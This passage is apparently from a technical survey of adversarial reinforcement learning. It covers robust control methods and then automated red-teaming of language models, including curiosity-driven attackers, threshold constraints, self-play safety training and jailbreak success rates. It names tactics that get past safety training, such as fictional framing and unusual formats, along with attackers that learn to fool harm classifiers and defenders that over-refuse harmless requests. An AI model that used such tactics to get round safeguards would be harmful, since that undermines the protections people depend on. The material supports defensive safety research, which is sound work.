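They tested the method on two small standard tasks. In one, the defender balances a pole on a cart while the attacker disturbs the speeds of both, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre. The method kept the cost below its limit of 30 and came close to a reward of 500. An earlier version with no safety constraint broke the limit from about episode 1,000 and earned slightly less. In the other task, the defender keeps a pendulum upright. The new method stayed safe but earned less than the old one. Neither comparison includes a Lagrangian method with a single combined attacker, so the experiments don't test the argument that led to the new penalty.

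### Estimating the worst cost without an attacker

The defender can also estimate the worst cost directly, without an explicit attacker for safety. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks that build up over time. For example, a light shone at a car's camera may gradually get stronger, making the car misjudge its lane a little more at each moment. In the paper's model, the error in the robot's readings can change only by a limited amount from one step to the next, but that limit grows as the attack goes on.

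TCRL maximises the return under three constraints, each with its own multiplier:

1. The worst-case safety cost stays below the limit.
2. Rewards at nearby steps are only weakly correlated, which is meant to stop an attacker from learning the reward pattern from past rewards.
3. The entropy of recent rewards, a measure of how spread out they are, changes only slowly.

For the first constraint, a neural network learns the cost that the robot would run up if every false reading led to the most expensive action possible:

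$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here c is the immediate cost, s′ is the next state and Ω(s′) is the set of actions that false readings within the permitted range could draw from the robot. The method finds this set by calculating upper and lower bounds on the output of the policy network. (The paper's loss function has a minimum over a′, which would estimate the lowest cost. This looks like a slip, because the definition has a maximum.)

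Xu and colleagues compared TCRL with the maximum-cost training of Liu and colleagues on a ball and a car. The table gives the safety cost under two attackers, one that builds up gradually and the plain maximum-cost one:

| Task | Gradual attack, no robust training | Gradual attack, trained on maximum cost | Gradual attack, TCRL | Maximum-cost attack, trained on maximum cost | Maximum-cost attack, TCRL |
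|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball, running | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car, circling | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car, running | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost in every task under the gradual attack, but it did worse than maximum-cost training in every task under the maximum-cost attack. Its normal reward was higher than maximum-cost training's in three tasks and almost the same in the fourth.

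The gradual attacker minimises the robot's reward minus a weighted safety cost, so it is the kind of combined attacker that Ganguly and colleagues warn about. Against TCRL, the plain maximum-cost attacker did roughly three to four times as much safety damage as the gradual attacker in all four tasks. This fits their argument, although the two attackers also differ in whether the attack has to build up gradually. The gradual attacker also failed to lower the reward, as TCRL's robots earned more under its attack than with no attack in every task. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the robots' caution in normal conditions, but an attacker that raises the reward it is trying to lower is not a very demanding test.

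Under the gradual attack, removing TCRL's cost constraint raised the running car's cost from 0.2 to 20.5. Removing the two reward constraints left its cost at zero but lowered its reward from 900 to 745. The other tasks followed much the same pattern.

### Robustness as a limit on the defender's losses

A defender with no safety limit still faces a trade-off, because training that prepares it for attacks often makes it worse at its task when nobody attacks. The floor that Andam and colleagues set on the return under attack can also depend on the normal return. The designer then chooses the largest share η of that return that the robot may lose under the worst attack:

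$$J(\mu)-\min_\nu J(\mu,\nu)\ \le\ \eta\,|J(\mu)|$$

With η = 0.2, the robot may lose 20%. The method can't measure the worst attack directly during training, so it uses upper bounds on the loss. Andam and colleagues show that three earlier robust training methods amount to penalising these bounds with a fixed weight. All the bounds include a penalty for how much false readings change the robot's behaviour, which helps explain why adding this penalty to other methods had worked well in practice.

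They then compared fixed weights with multipliers that adjust during training. Some robots had only the behaviour penalty, while others also had Radial, a term that trains the policy to do well even if its action probabilities shift in the most harmful direction. "Attacked" is the lowest score against 2,328 attackers from three families.

| Robot and penalty | Fixed weight: normal | Fixed weight: attacked | Multiplier: normal | Multiplier: attacked |
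|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, behaviour | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Half-cheetah, with Radial | 5,272 | 4,614 | 5,903 | 3,728 |
| Hopper, behaviour | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Hopper, with Radial | 2,877 | 1,054 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker, behaviour | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| Walker, with Radial | 4,588 | 3,977 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The multiplier improved the attacked score in four of the six rows and the normal score in three. The walker with only the behaviour penalty was the clearest success. Its normal score fell by 6%, but its score under attack was almost ten times as high. The hopper with the same penalty scored worse both normally and under attack.

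The tolerance η did not reliably limit how much of their scores the robots lost under attack. Both hoppers had a tolerance of 20% but lost 53% and 43%. The walkers had a tolerance of 10% but lost 33% and 17%. Of the six robots, only the half-cheetah with the behaviour penalty stayed within its tolerance, which was 50%. To keep training stable, Andam and colleagues estimate some terms in the bounds and drop others, and they acknowledge that dropping terms can lead to violations. A stricter tolerance didn't always help. Against one family of attackers, the half-cheetah with Radial scored 4,680 at a tolerance of 20% but only 888 at 10%.

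### Softening the attacker

A designer can instead make the attacker less single-minded. In Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, the attacker pays a penalty for departing from random noise within the permitted range. Its best strategy is to choose each false reading s̃ with probability

$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\ \propto\ p(\tilde s\mid s)\,e^{-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha}$$

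where p is the random noise, V is the return the defender can expect after acting on the false reading, and α is the weight of the penalty. The KL penalty gave the adversary of Qu and colleagues a strategy of the same form, with the real partner's habits in place of random noise. The defender therefore practises against a range of errors, with the worst ones most common.

The attacker's strategy can be computed from the defender's estimate of its return, without separate reinforcement learning or extra runs in the environment. This shortcut depends on the game being zero-sum. Nakanishi and colleagues count the penalty in both players' returns, with opposite signs, and prove that the attacker's value is then the negative of the defender's.

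They compared this with the same learning algorithm without an attacker and with a separately trained attacker that pays no penalty. Each cell gives the normal score and then the lowest score across a set of attacks:

| Robot | No attacker | Separately trained attacker | Softened attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
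| Walker | 5,866 / 337 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

The trade-off varies greatly between robots. The half-cheetah lost almost half its normal score in exchange for robustness, while the ant lost nothing. The separately trained attacker needed between four and eleven times as many steps in the environment and still produced a less robust defender on every robot except the hopper. The two attackers differ in how they learn as well as in the penalty, so softness may not be the main reason for the difference in robustness. On the walker, simply penalising changes in behaviour gave the best score under attack of any method, 5,180.

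Even with the softer attacker, attacks still had to be limited. When the ant collected all its experience under attack, it became too pessimistic and training failed. Mixing attacked and normal experience in equal parts generally worked well.

### Choosing among several policies after deployment

All these methods set the defender's compromise before anyone knows how strong the attacks will be. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) postpone this choice with PROTECTED, which trains a small set of policies and lets the robot learn after deployment which one to use. The robot draws a policy at random at the start of each episode, and afterwards it shifts probability towards policies that have earned more reward.

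The set should contain only non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. For example, the trot would be dominated if a mixture of sprinting and shuffling matched or beat it on both speed and steadiness.

PROTECTED builds the set one policy at a time. Given existing policies μ₁ to μ_k, it looks for a new policy and an attacker together:

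$$\max_{\mu,\nu}\Big[J(\mu,\nu)-\max_{i\le k}J(\mu_i,\nu)\Big]$$

The attacker looks for disturbances that the new policy can handle and the existing ones can't, so it gains nothing from an attack that harms every policy equally. The design is close to PAIRED, in which the attacker's reward is a second agent's return minus the defender's. It is non-zero-sum in a similar way, because the attacker benefits when the new policy does well.

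Liu, Deng and colleagues prove that with K policies, episodes of H steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, the robot's average shortfall after T episodes is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}+\delta$$

where δ is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it. With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is still 20% of the largest possible return, so the guarantee is loose. They also construct a problem with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies falls short by at least 0.25 against some attacker. For episodes of 20 steps, that is more than a million policies.

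PROTECTED did much better in experiments than these results would suggest. With five policies, it outscored three earlier methods on all four robots, both without attacks and under the worst of four attacks. The largest gain was on the walker. WocaR, an earlier method that trains a single policy with an estimate of its worst-case return, scored 4,156 without attacks and 2,722 under the worst one, while PROTECTED scored 6,319 and 5,803. On the hopper, the scores were nearly the same. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under the strongest attack, and on the ant PROTECTED also scored higher when attacks switched on and off.

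Training takes about twice as long as with the earlier methods, and the robot may need up to 800 episodes to settle on the right policy. Those episodes are easy to run in a simulator, but a real robot might fall or crash in many of them, which makes this approach hard to combine with a strict safety limit.

Scores from different studies can't be used to rank these methods, even though the studies use the same simulated robots and the same limits on false readings. WocaR's lowest score under attack on the half-cheetah is 4,269 in Liu, Deng and colleagues' comparison and 1,566 in Nakanishi and colleagues'. Andam and colleagues report 4,397 for WocaR with the behaviour penalty and −89 without it.

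## Red-teaming language models with attack success as a constraint

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the faults. For a language model, the inputs are prompts, and the misbehaviour might be abusive text or instructions for a crime. Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers also train a second language model to write the attacks. Some red-teaming methods put a constraint on the attacker's objective, whereas safe reinforcement learning constrains the defender. The attacker has to succeed often enough, and beyond that it earns reward only for varying its attacks.

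Variety matters because red-teaming aims to find as many faults as possible, and an attacker that repeatedly exploits the same weakness has found only one.

### Why an attacker rewarded for success repeats itself

In the usual set-up, the defender stays fixed. The attacker, with policy ν, writes a prompt x, the defender gives an answer y, and a classifier gives the answer a harm score R(y) between 0 and 1. The attacker's objective is

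$$\max_\nu\ \mathbb{E}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu,\nu_{\text{ref}})$$

where ν_ref is the model the attacker started from. The KL penalty keeps its prompts close to ordinary language.

Attackers rewarded only for their prompts' scores miss most of the prompts that would work. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) attribute this mainly to two facts: finding other prompts that work equally well brings no extra reward, and training reinforces whichever prompts the attacker finds first. For example, if ten different prompts each score 0.9 on average, an attacker that uses only one of them earns 0.9, the same as an attacker that rotates among all ten.

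The KL penalty does little to keep the attacker's prompts varied. Under this objective, the best policy uses each prompt with probability proportional to ν_ref(x)e^(R/β), where R is the prompt's average score. With β = 0.001, the value used in *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), raising a prompt's score from 0.90 to 0.91 multiplies its weight by e^10, or about 22,000. A larger β gives more variety, but Hong and colleagues found that the attacks then succeed less often, because the attacker stays close to the reference model, which isn't good at attacking.

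Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this narrowing in three training runs. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, trained alongside a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini. It earned 1 if a judge model classed the defender's answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. For each harmful request in its training set, the attacker wrote 16 attacks, and the algorithm gave attack i the credit

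$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four attacks succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets 1.73 and each failure −0.58. A fourth copy of the same trick gets as much credit as a new one.

Each run had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. Tava tested the attacker on 26 requests that it hadn't trained on, with eight attacks for each. Tava used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, to measure the average distance between attacks on the same request. The table compares this spread with the untrained attacker's. The success rates are for the first attack on each request, against the original defender.

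| Run | Spread after 12 rounds | Spread, adjusted for length | Success before training | Success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 71% | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 63% | 72% | 0% | 77% |

The adjustment is needed because the attacks grew to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Even with the adjustment, the attackers lost about 30% of their spread. The loss came late, and in two of the runs the spread first rose to 141% and 166% of its starting value.

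The attackers' tactics changed too. Requests framed as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three batches of training attacks and 63% in the last three. Requests for an unusual format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. However, most attacks were not near-copies of each other, and the third attacker's successes were still spread across four main tactics.

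Tava tested only one reward, so the study can't show how much of the narrowing came from rewarding success alone. Training also stopped early, partly for budget reasons, after interim results had passed the study's threshold for reduced diversity. Stopping at that point may make the result look more certain than it is.

Making the attacker's wording more random doesn't make its strategies more varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that their attackers settled on fictional framings, even though part of the reward was for coherent prompts that followed an assigned strategy. They then tried two methods of keeping word choice random. A bonus for randomness raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%, and a larger bonus made the text incoherent. The other method changed neither figure noticeably.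 The researchers read the attacks and found mostly new wording for the same few strategies. They suggest rewarding differences in strategy directly.

### A weighted sum of success, novelty and readability

Hong and colleagues had already tried rewarding novelty in 2024. Leaving out the KL penalty and a small bonus for randomness, their attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)+w_N N(x)+w_G G(x)\big].$$

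N(x) is the prompt's novelty, which is high when the prompt shares few phrases with the attacker's earlier prompts and differs from them in meaning. A prompt becomes less novel as the attacker repeats it, which gives the attacker an incentive to try different ones. G(x) is the prompt's readability, as scored by a classifier that detects gibberish.

These extra terms depend on the attacker's prompts, not on the defender's answer. If the earlier prompts are held fixed, these terms are private, like the attacker's cost in the guarding game. A one-prompt game in which the defender tries to minimise R would therefore have the same equilibria as some zero-sum game, although the attacker would prepare the defender for a different mix of attacks.

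With an attacker based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this objective produced much more varied attacks than rewarding success alone. The attacks succeeded about as often on one task and more often on another. In tests of each term, the randomness bonus slightly increased variety of meaning but not of wording, while the novelty rewards increased both.

The attacker also found 196 prompts that led Llama 2, a model trained to avoid toxic answers, to give answers the classifier labeled toxic. But the four examples in the main text are ordinary questions with odd or unhelpful answers, and the classifier rated one of these answers 94% likely to be toxic. The classifier may therefore have been wrong about some of the 196.

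Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weight on novelty needs tuning and can depend on the model or task. If the weight is too high, the attacker writes prompts that are new but harmless.

### Maximising variety above a threshold

Zhao and colleagues turn success and readability into limits:

$$\max_\nu\ \mathbb{E}[N(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[R(y)]\ge d,\quad \mathbb{E}[G(x)]\ge g$$

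Here d is the required average harm score and g the required readability. (They keep the small KL and randomness terms in the objective.) An example with four possible attackers, all readable, shows what the threshold changes:

| Attacker | Harm score | Novelty | Score + 0.5 × novelty | Score + 1.5 × novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one extreme attack | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Rotates among a few attacks | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
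| Uses many kinds of attack | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Writes varied, mostly harmless prompts | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.73 |

Judged on success alone, the first attacker is best. With a threshold of 0.7, the first three qualify, and the third is chosen because it is the most novel. The first attacker's more extreme results give it no advantage. A weighted sum also picks the third attacker, but only if the weight on novelty is between 0.65 and 1.2. At 0.5 it picks the second attacker, and at 1.5 it picks the harmless one.

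The right weight also depends on the defender. If a safer defender halves all the harm scores, the range of weights that selects the third attacker becomes 0.33 to 0.6, so a weight of 1 now selects the harmless prompts. The right threshold depends on the defender too, since no attacker in the example could then reach 0.7. The designer would have to lower it, but could at least choose it by deciding how much success is enough.

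Zhao and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they switched from a GPT-2 defender to two safer Llama models. With its weights unchanged, the weighted-sum attacker succeeded much less often. The threshold attacker succeeded more often and produced more varied attacks, although the researchers had chosen its threshold of 0.6 to match the success rate of an attacker trained on success alone.

One argument for the threshold is that there is little reason to prefer an attack scoring 0.96 to one scoring 0.83. But the threshold applies to the average score, so while it is binding, a higher-scoring attack still earns more reward because it can offset a failure elsewhere. The results suggest that the attackers did offset failures this way. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the shares of attacks that succeeded, meaning they scored above 0.5, were 49%, 69% and 87%. If every attack had scored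 0.7, all of them would have succeeded. A designer who wanted to treat all sufficiently harmful answers alike could cap each score before averaging.

### Does the threshold itself help?

Zhao and colleagues also measure novelty differently. Hong and colleagues compare each prompt with all earlier ones, which works less well as the history grows. Suppose an unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.1 to 10,000 earlier prompts. After 16 exact copies, the average is still only 0.101, so the attacker can keep earning almost the full novelty reward by repeating the prompt. Zhao and colleagues compare each prompt with only the 16 most similar earlier ones, so after 16 copies the average similarity is 1 and the novelty reward is at its minimum.

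Their experiments roughly separate the two changes. They trained attackers of the same size three times with each objective and adjusted the weights so that the success rates were similar. In the table, variety of meaning is the Vendi score, which rises with the number of effectively different attacks in a sample.

| Objective | Novelty compared with | Successful attacks | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
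|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | – | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| Weighted sum | All earlier prompts | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.076 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 16 most similar | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.110 |
| Weighted sum | All earlier prompts | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | All earlier prompts | 69.2% | 0.79 | 0.117 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 16 most similar | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.123 |
| Weighted sum | 16 most similar | 48.1% | 0.83 | 0.102 |
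| Threshold of 0.5 | 16 most similar | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.128 |

Two pairs of rows give a nearly fair test of the threshold. In the first pair, both attackers had a success rate of 69.2% and compared their prompts with the whole history, and the threshold raised the variety of meaning from 0.084 to 0.117. In the second, both had a success rate of about 48% and compared their prompts with the 16 most similar past prompts, and the variety of meaning rose from 0.102 to 0.128. The variety of wording hardly changed in either pair. The attackers with the threshold also had a limit on gibberish instead of a weight, but this made only a slight difference in a separate test.

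This result is a little surprising. A Lagrange multiplier that has settled is just a fixed weight, so a well-tuned weighted sum with the same success rate should produce attacks that are about as varied. One possible explanation is that the multiplier never settled.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their attackers had merely learned to fool the classifier. They rescored the attacks with a second classifier not used in training. The success rate of the attacker trained on success alone fell sharply. Threshold attackers had higher success rates on the second classifier than weighted-sum attackers that had scored similarly on the first, and the drop was smaller when the target success rate was lower. An attacker with a lower target gains less from exploiting the first classifier's mistakes.

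### Limiting gibberish, and why the multiplier oscillates

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, compare several red-teaming methods using shared code. Their standard problem keeps harm as something to maximise and limits only gibberish:

$$\max_\nu\ J_{\text{harm}}+w_NJ_{\text{novelty}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{gib}}\le\tau$$

Each J is an average over the attacker's prompts, and τ is 0.1. The limit stops the attacker from earning reward with meaningless strings that happen to trigger the classifier. But the attacker still earns more reward when answers are more extreme, including in Zheng and colleagues' version of DiveR-CT, which omits the threshold on success.

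The multiplier λ is the weight on gibberish. As usual, each update adds η(J_gib − τ) to it, and Zheng and colleagues use a step size η of 0.1. The table works through three updates from λ = 1, for that step size and for one 20 times as large, supposing the gibberish scores are the same in both cases:

| Update | Gibberish score | λ with η = 0.1 | λ with η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.050 | 2.0 |
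| 2 | 0.40 | 1.080 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.075 | 2.5 |

With the larger step, λ is still 2.5 after the attacker has met the limit, and at a gibberish score of 0.05, λ falls by only 0.1 per update. While λ falls, the attacker gives up harm and novelty to make its prompts more readable than the limit requires. Once λ is low enough, gibberish increases the attacker's reward again, the score rises above the limit, and the cycle repeats. This happens because λ responds to the attacker's latest prompts, but the attacker needs several updates to respond to λ. A small step makes the swings smaller, but λ may then take too long to reach a useful value. Zheng and colleagues report that a badly chosen step size caused severe oscillation and unstable training.

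Their remedy is to choose λ by minimising a cross-entropy loss,

$$-(1-v)\log(1-\lambda)-v\log\lambda$$

where v is 1 if the attacker has broken the limit and 0 if it hasn't. A gradient step raises λ by η/λ after a violation and lowers it by η/(1 − λ) otherwise. The size of the violation no longer matters, so a gibberish score of 0.9 moves λ no further than a score of 0.11. In the experiments, λ became much steadier, and the attacker wrote less gibberish while its harm scores stayed high.

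With this remedy, however, the loss is defined only for λ between 0 and 1, so the weight on gibberish can never exceed the weight on harm, which is 1. If a weight of 1 isn't enough to keep the attacker's text readable, this version can't enforce the limit.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar oscillation in the multiplier on success, λ, but regard it as useful. They keep every successful attack from training and don't need the attacker afterwards, so it doesn't matter if the attacker sometimes violates the success constraint. When λ is low, the novelty reward pulls the attacker away from its current attacks. When λ rises again, the attacker has to learn to succeed from this new starting point, while the novelty reward steers it away from old topics. This might be why the threshold did better than a fixed weight, but the researchers didn't test a threshold with a steady multiplier. Their update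 rule probably makes the oscillation larger, because it changes λ by a greater proportion when λ is high. If the average harm score is 0.2 below the threshold, λ rises from 1 to 1.04, but from 5 to 6.1.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that constrained methods do better than weighted ones. Their comparison is weaker evidence of the cause, because their DiveR-CT differs from the weighted method of Hong and colleagues in how it measures novelty as well as in the limit on gibberish. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-2 models for the attackers and the defender in each task. No method scored above 0.5 on their combined measure of harm and variety, which counts only readable prompts.

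### Whether more varied attacks make a safer defender

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training defenders on the attacks they had collected. For each defender, they took successful attacks from one of three attackers: the one trained on success alone, a weighted-sum attacker, or one with a threshold of 0.7. They paired each attack with a randomly chosen refusal and added twice as many ordinary instructions to keep the defender useful. They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 defender on the mixture, repeating the process three times for each attacker.

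The defenders were tested on three outside collections of harmful prompts. Those trained on the threshold attacker's data resisted best, followed by those trained on data from the weighted-sum attacker and then those trained on data from the attacker rewarded only for success. The defenders' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning were mostly unaffected.

This is direct evidence that variety helps a defender against attacks it hasn't seen. But the weighted-sum and threshold attackers measured novelty differently, so we can't tell how much of the defender's improvement came from the threshold. The general tests also don't measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that look harmful, so a defender that had learned to refuse anything suspicious would have done well. The outside prompts were fixed lists, not attacks adapted to this defender, and robots that resisted a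 familiar attacker often failed against one trained specifically to beat them.

A method without a threshold can also produce attacks varied enough to help the defender. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains the attacker as a GFlowNet, a model meant to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so equally effective attacks should come up equally often. Defenders trained on these attacks also resisted attacks from other red-teaming methods based on reinforcement learning. However, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that GFlowNet training is unstable and that noisy rewards make GFlowNets more likely to collapse onto a few attacks. Their version learns from comparisons between pairs of attacks and includes a term that discourages gibberish.

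Bullwinkel and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that training on narrow attacks leaves a defender vulnerable to other attacks. Training with their strongest attacker cut the success rate of one standard set of harmful requests against the defender from 18.8% to 4.7%. The success rate of a set of well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that their attacker's narrow range may be the reason, but they didn't test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

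## Language-model safety training with opposed rewards

Red-teaming attackers usually train against a fixed defender. If both models train at once, the designer also has to choose the defender's reward, and the simplest choice is the negative of the attacker's. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the best-developed argument for this choice in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, which presents a method called Self-RedTeam. They prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game answers every prompt safely.

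### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both sides. One exchange has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed request, which may be harmful (write a program that deletes government files) or harmless (write one that reads public government files).
2. It rewrites the seed. A harmful request should keep its aim but become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
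3. The same model, now acting as the defender, answers the rewritten request.
4. A judge model called WildGuard decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

Each role reasons privately before it writes, and the other role sees only the final text.

The defender gains r_harm for a harmless answer and loses r_harm for a harmful one. It also gains r_ref for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r_ref for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the total. With r_harm = 1 and r_ref = 0.5, the rewards are:

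| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that isn't a refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Helpful, safe answer | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker therefore looks for both harmful answers and needless refusals. Both roles also receive a small reward for following the reasoning format, and the attacker receives another for preserving the seed's intent. Without the reward for preserving intent, the attacker could turn every harmless seed into a harmful request, and the defender would get no practice at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

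At each training step, the model plays a batch of exchanges. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds, and the other half go straight to the defender. The algorithm subtracts a small KL penalty for drifting from the original model, then rescales each role's rewards by their own mean and standard deviation. It then updates the shared model once. Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to normalise the roles separately. If the defender wins most exchanges, its rewards are mostly positive and the attacker's mostly negative. With a shared average, training would then reinforce nearly everything the defender wrote and discourage nearly everything the attacker wrote. The full method also trains on 30,000 ordinary requests, with answers from the original model, to preserve the model's conversational ability.

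### Self-play against fixed requests

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that had already been through safety training. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised with tactics from real users, along with harmless requests phrased in the same style. Other researchers generated HarmBench's attacks by targeting other models. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger model.

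| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed requests + ordinary examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play + ordinary examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

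Self-play made this defender safer than training on fixed requests did, but it also answered slightly fewer harmless requests. The advantage was narrower on other models. With ordinary examples included, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 48.9% of WildJailbreak requests after self-play and 56.6% after fixed training, but on HarmBench the rates were 16.1% and 15.9%. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.1.

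The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of an attacker that adapts. The fixed requests appear to be the same plain ones that self-play uses as seeds, so only the self-play defender practised on disguised requests. No run changed the attacker's reward, so the results can't show that opposed rewards work better than others.

Self-play also helped against attackers that adapt to the defender. PAIR, which revises a prompt after seeing each answer, succeeded 21.8% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 10.8% against the trained one. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, still succeeded on 66% of its targets after training, down from 76%.

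The effects on general ability were mixed. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 78.9%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 80.4% to 74.3% even with the ordinary examples. The large AlpacaEval losses in the table probably come from the private-reasoning format, because training on fixed requests also caused them, and self-play without that format scored 37.7%.

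Training the defender also kept the attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues sorted about 250 attacks from each of two attackers by main tactic. The attacker trained against a frozen defender wrapped the request in a detailed story 86% of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time. A frozen defender never learns to resist a tactic that works, so its attacker can keep using it.

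### The equilibrium guarantee

The theorem concerns a simplified game. Let r(x, y) be the defender's reward for answering prompt x with y. It is −1 if the judge considers the answer unsafe and between 0 and 1 otherwise. The players solve

$$\min_{\nu}\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where ν is the attacker's policy and μ is the defender's. At a Nash equilibrium, r is at least 0 for every prompt, including those that the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

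1. Suppose the defender answers some prompt x₀ unsafely at equilibrium.
2. The attacker could send x₀ every time, which would give the defender −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so its current strategy must already hold the defender to −1.
4. But the defender could refuse everything and get at least 0. It would gain by switching, so this isn't an equilibrium.

The theorem applies only if refusals always score at least 0 and unsafe answers always score below 0. The rewards in the first table meet this condition because r_harm is larger than r_ref. If r_ref were larger, refusing a harmless request would score below 0, and a harmful answer to that request would score above 0.

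It also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt and that training reaches an equilibrium, which nobody has proved. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so the defender can be at equilibrium and still give harmful answers that the judge misses. Liu and colleagues tested for overfitting to the judge by training with a different one, Qwen3Guard, and found that the defender still improved when WildGuard scored it. The gains are therefore less likely to come from one judge's errors, but both judges could miss the same harmful answers.

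A further gap arises because language models sample their answers at random. Suppose the defender answers x₀ unsafely 40% of the time, earning −1 for each unsafe answer and 1 for each safe one. Its average reward is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An attacker that sends x₀ holds the defender to 0.2 rather than −1, so the contradiction disappears. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem therefore guarantees safety only on average for each prompt.

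The theorem's game leaves out the extra rewards for format and for preserving the seed's intent. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as rules that limit which policies each side may use, and argue that the guarantee then covers every attacker that follows the rules. Their proof needs a small repair, because one rule forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, but step 4 relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers the others safely.

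### Failures the attacker isn't paid to find

The proof depends on the attacker gaining from every unsafe answer. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful request, about weapons and about fraud, and the defender loses 1 for helping with either. It has learned to refuse the first kind but not the second:

| Request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker with opposed reward | Attacker paid only for weapons |
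|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | Helps | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With opposed rewards, once the defender refuses requests about weapons, the attacker switches to requests about fraud, and the defender has to learn to refuse those too. An attacker rewarded only for eliciting answers about weapons gains nothing by switching. If it keeps producing weapons requests, the defender is never trained on fraud requests, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The game is then at a Nash equilibrium in which the defender would still give an unsafe answer to a request about fraud.

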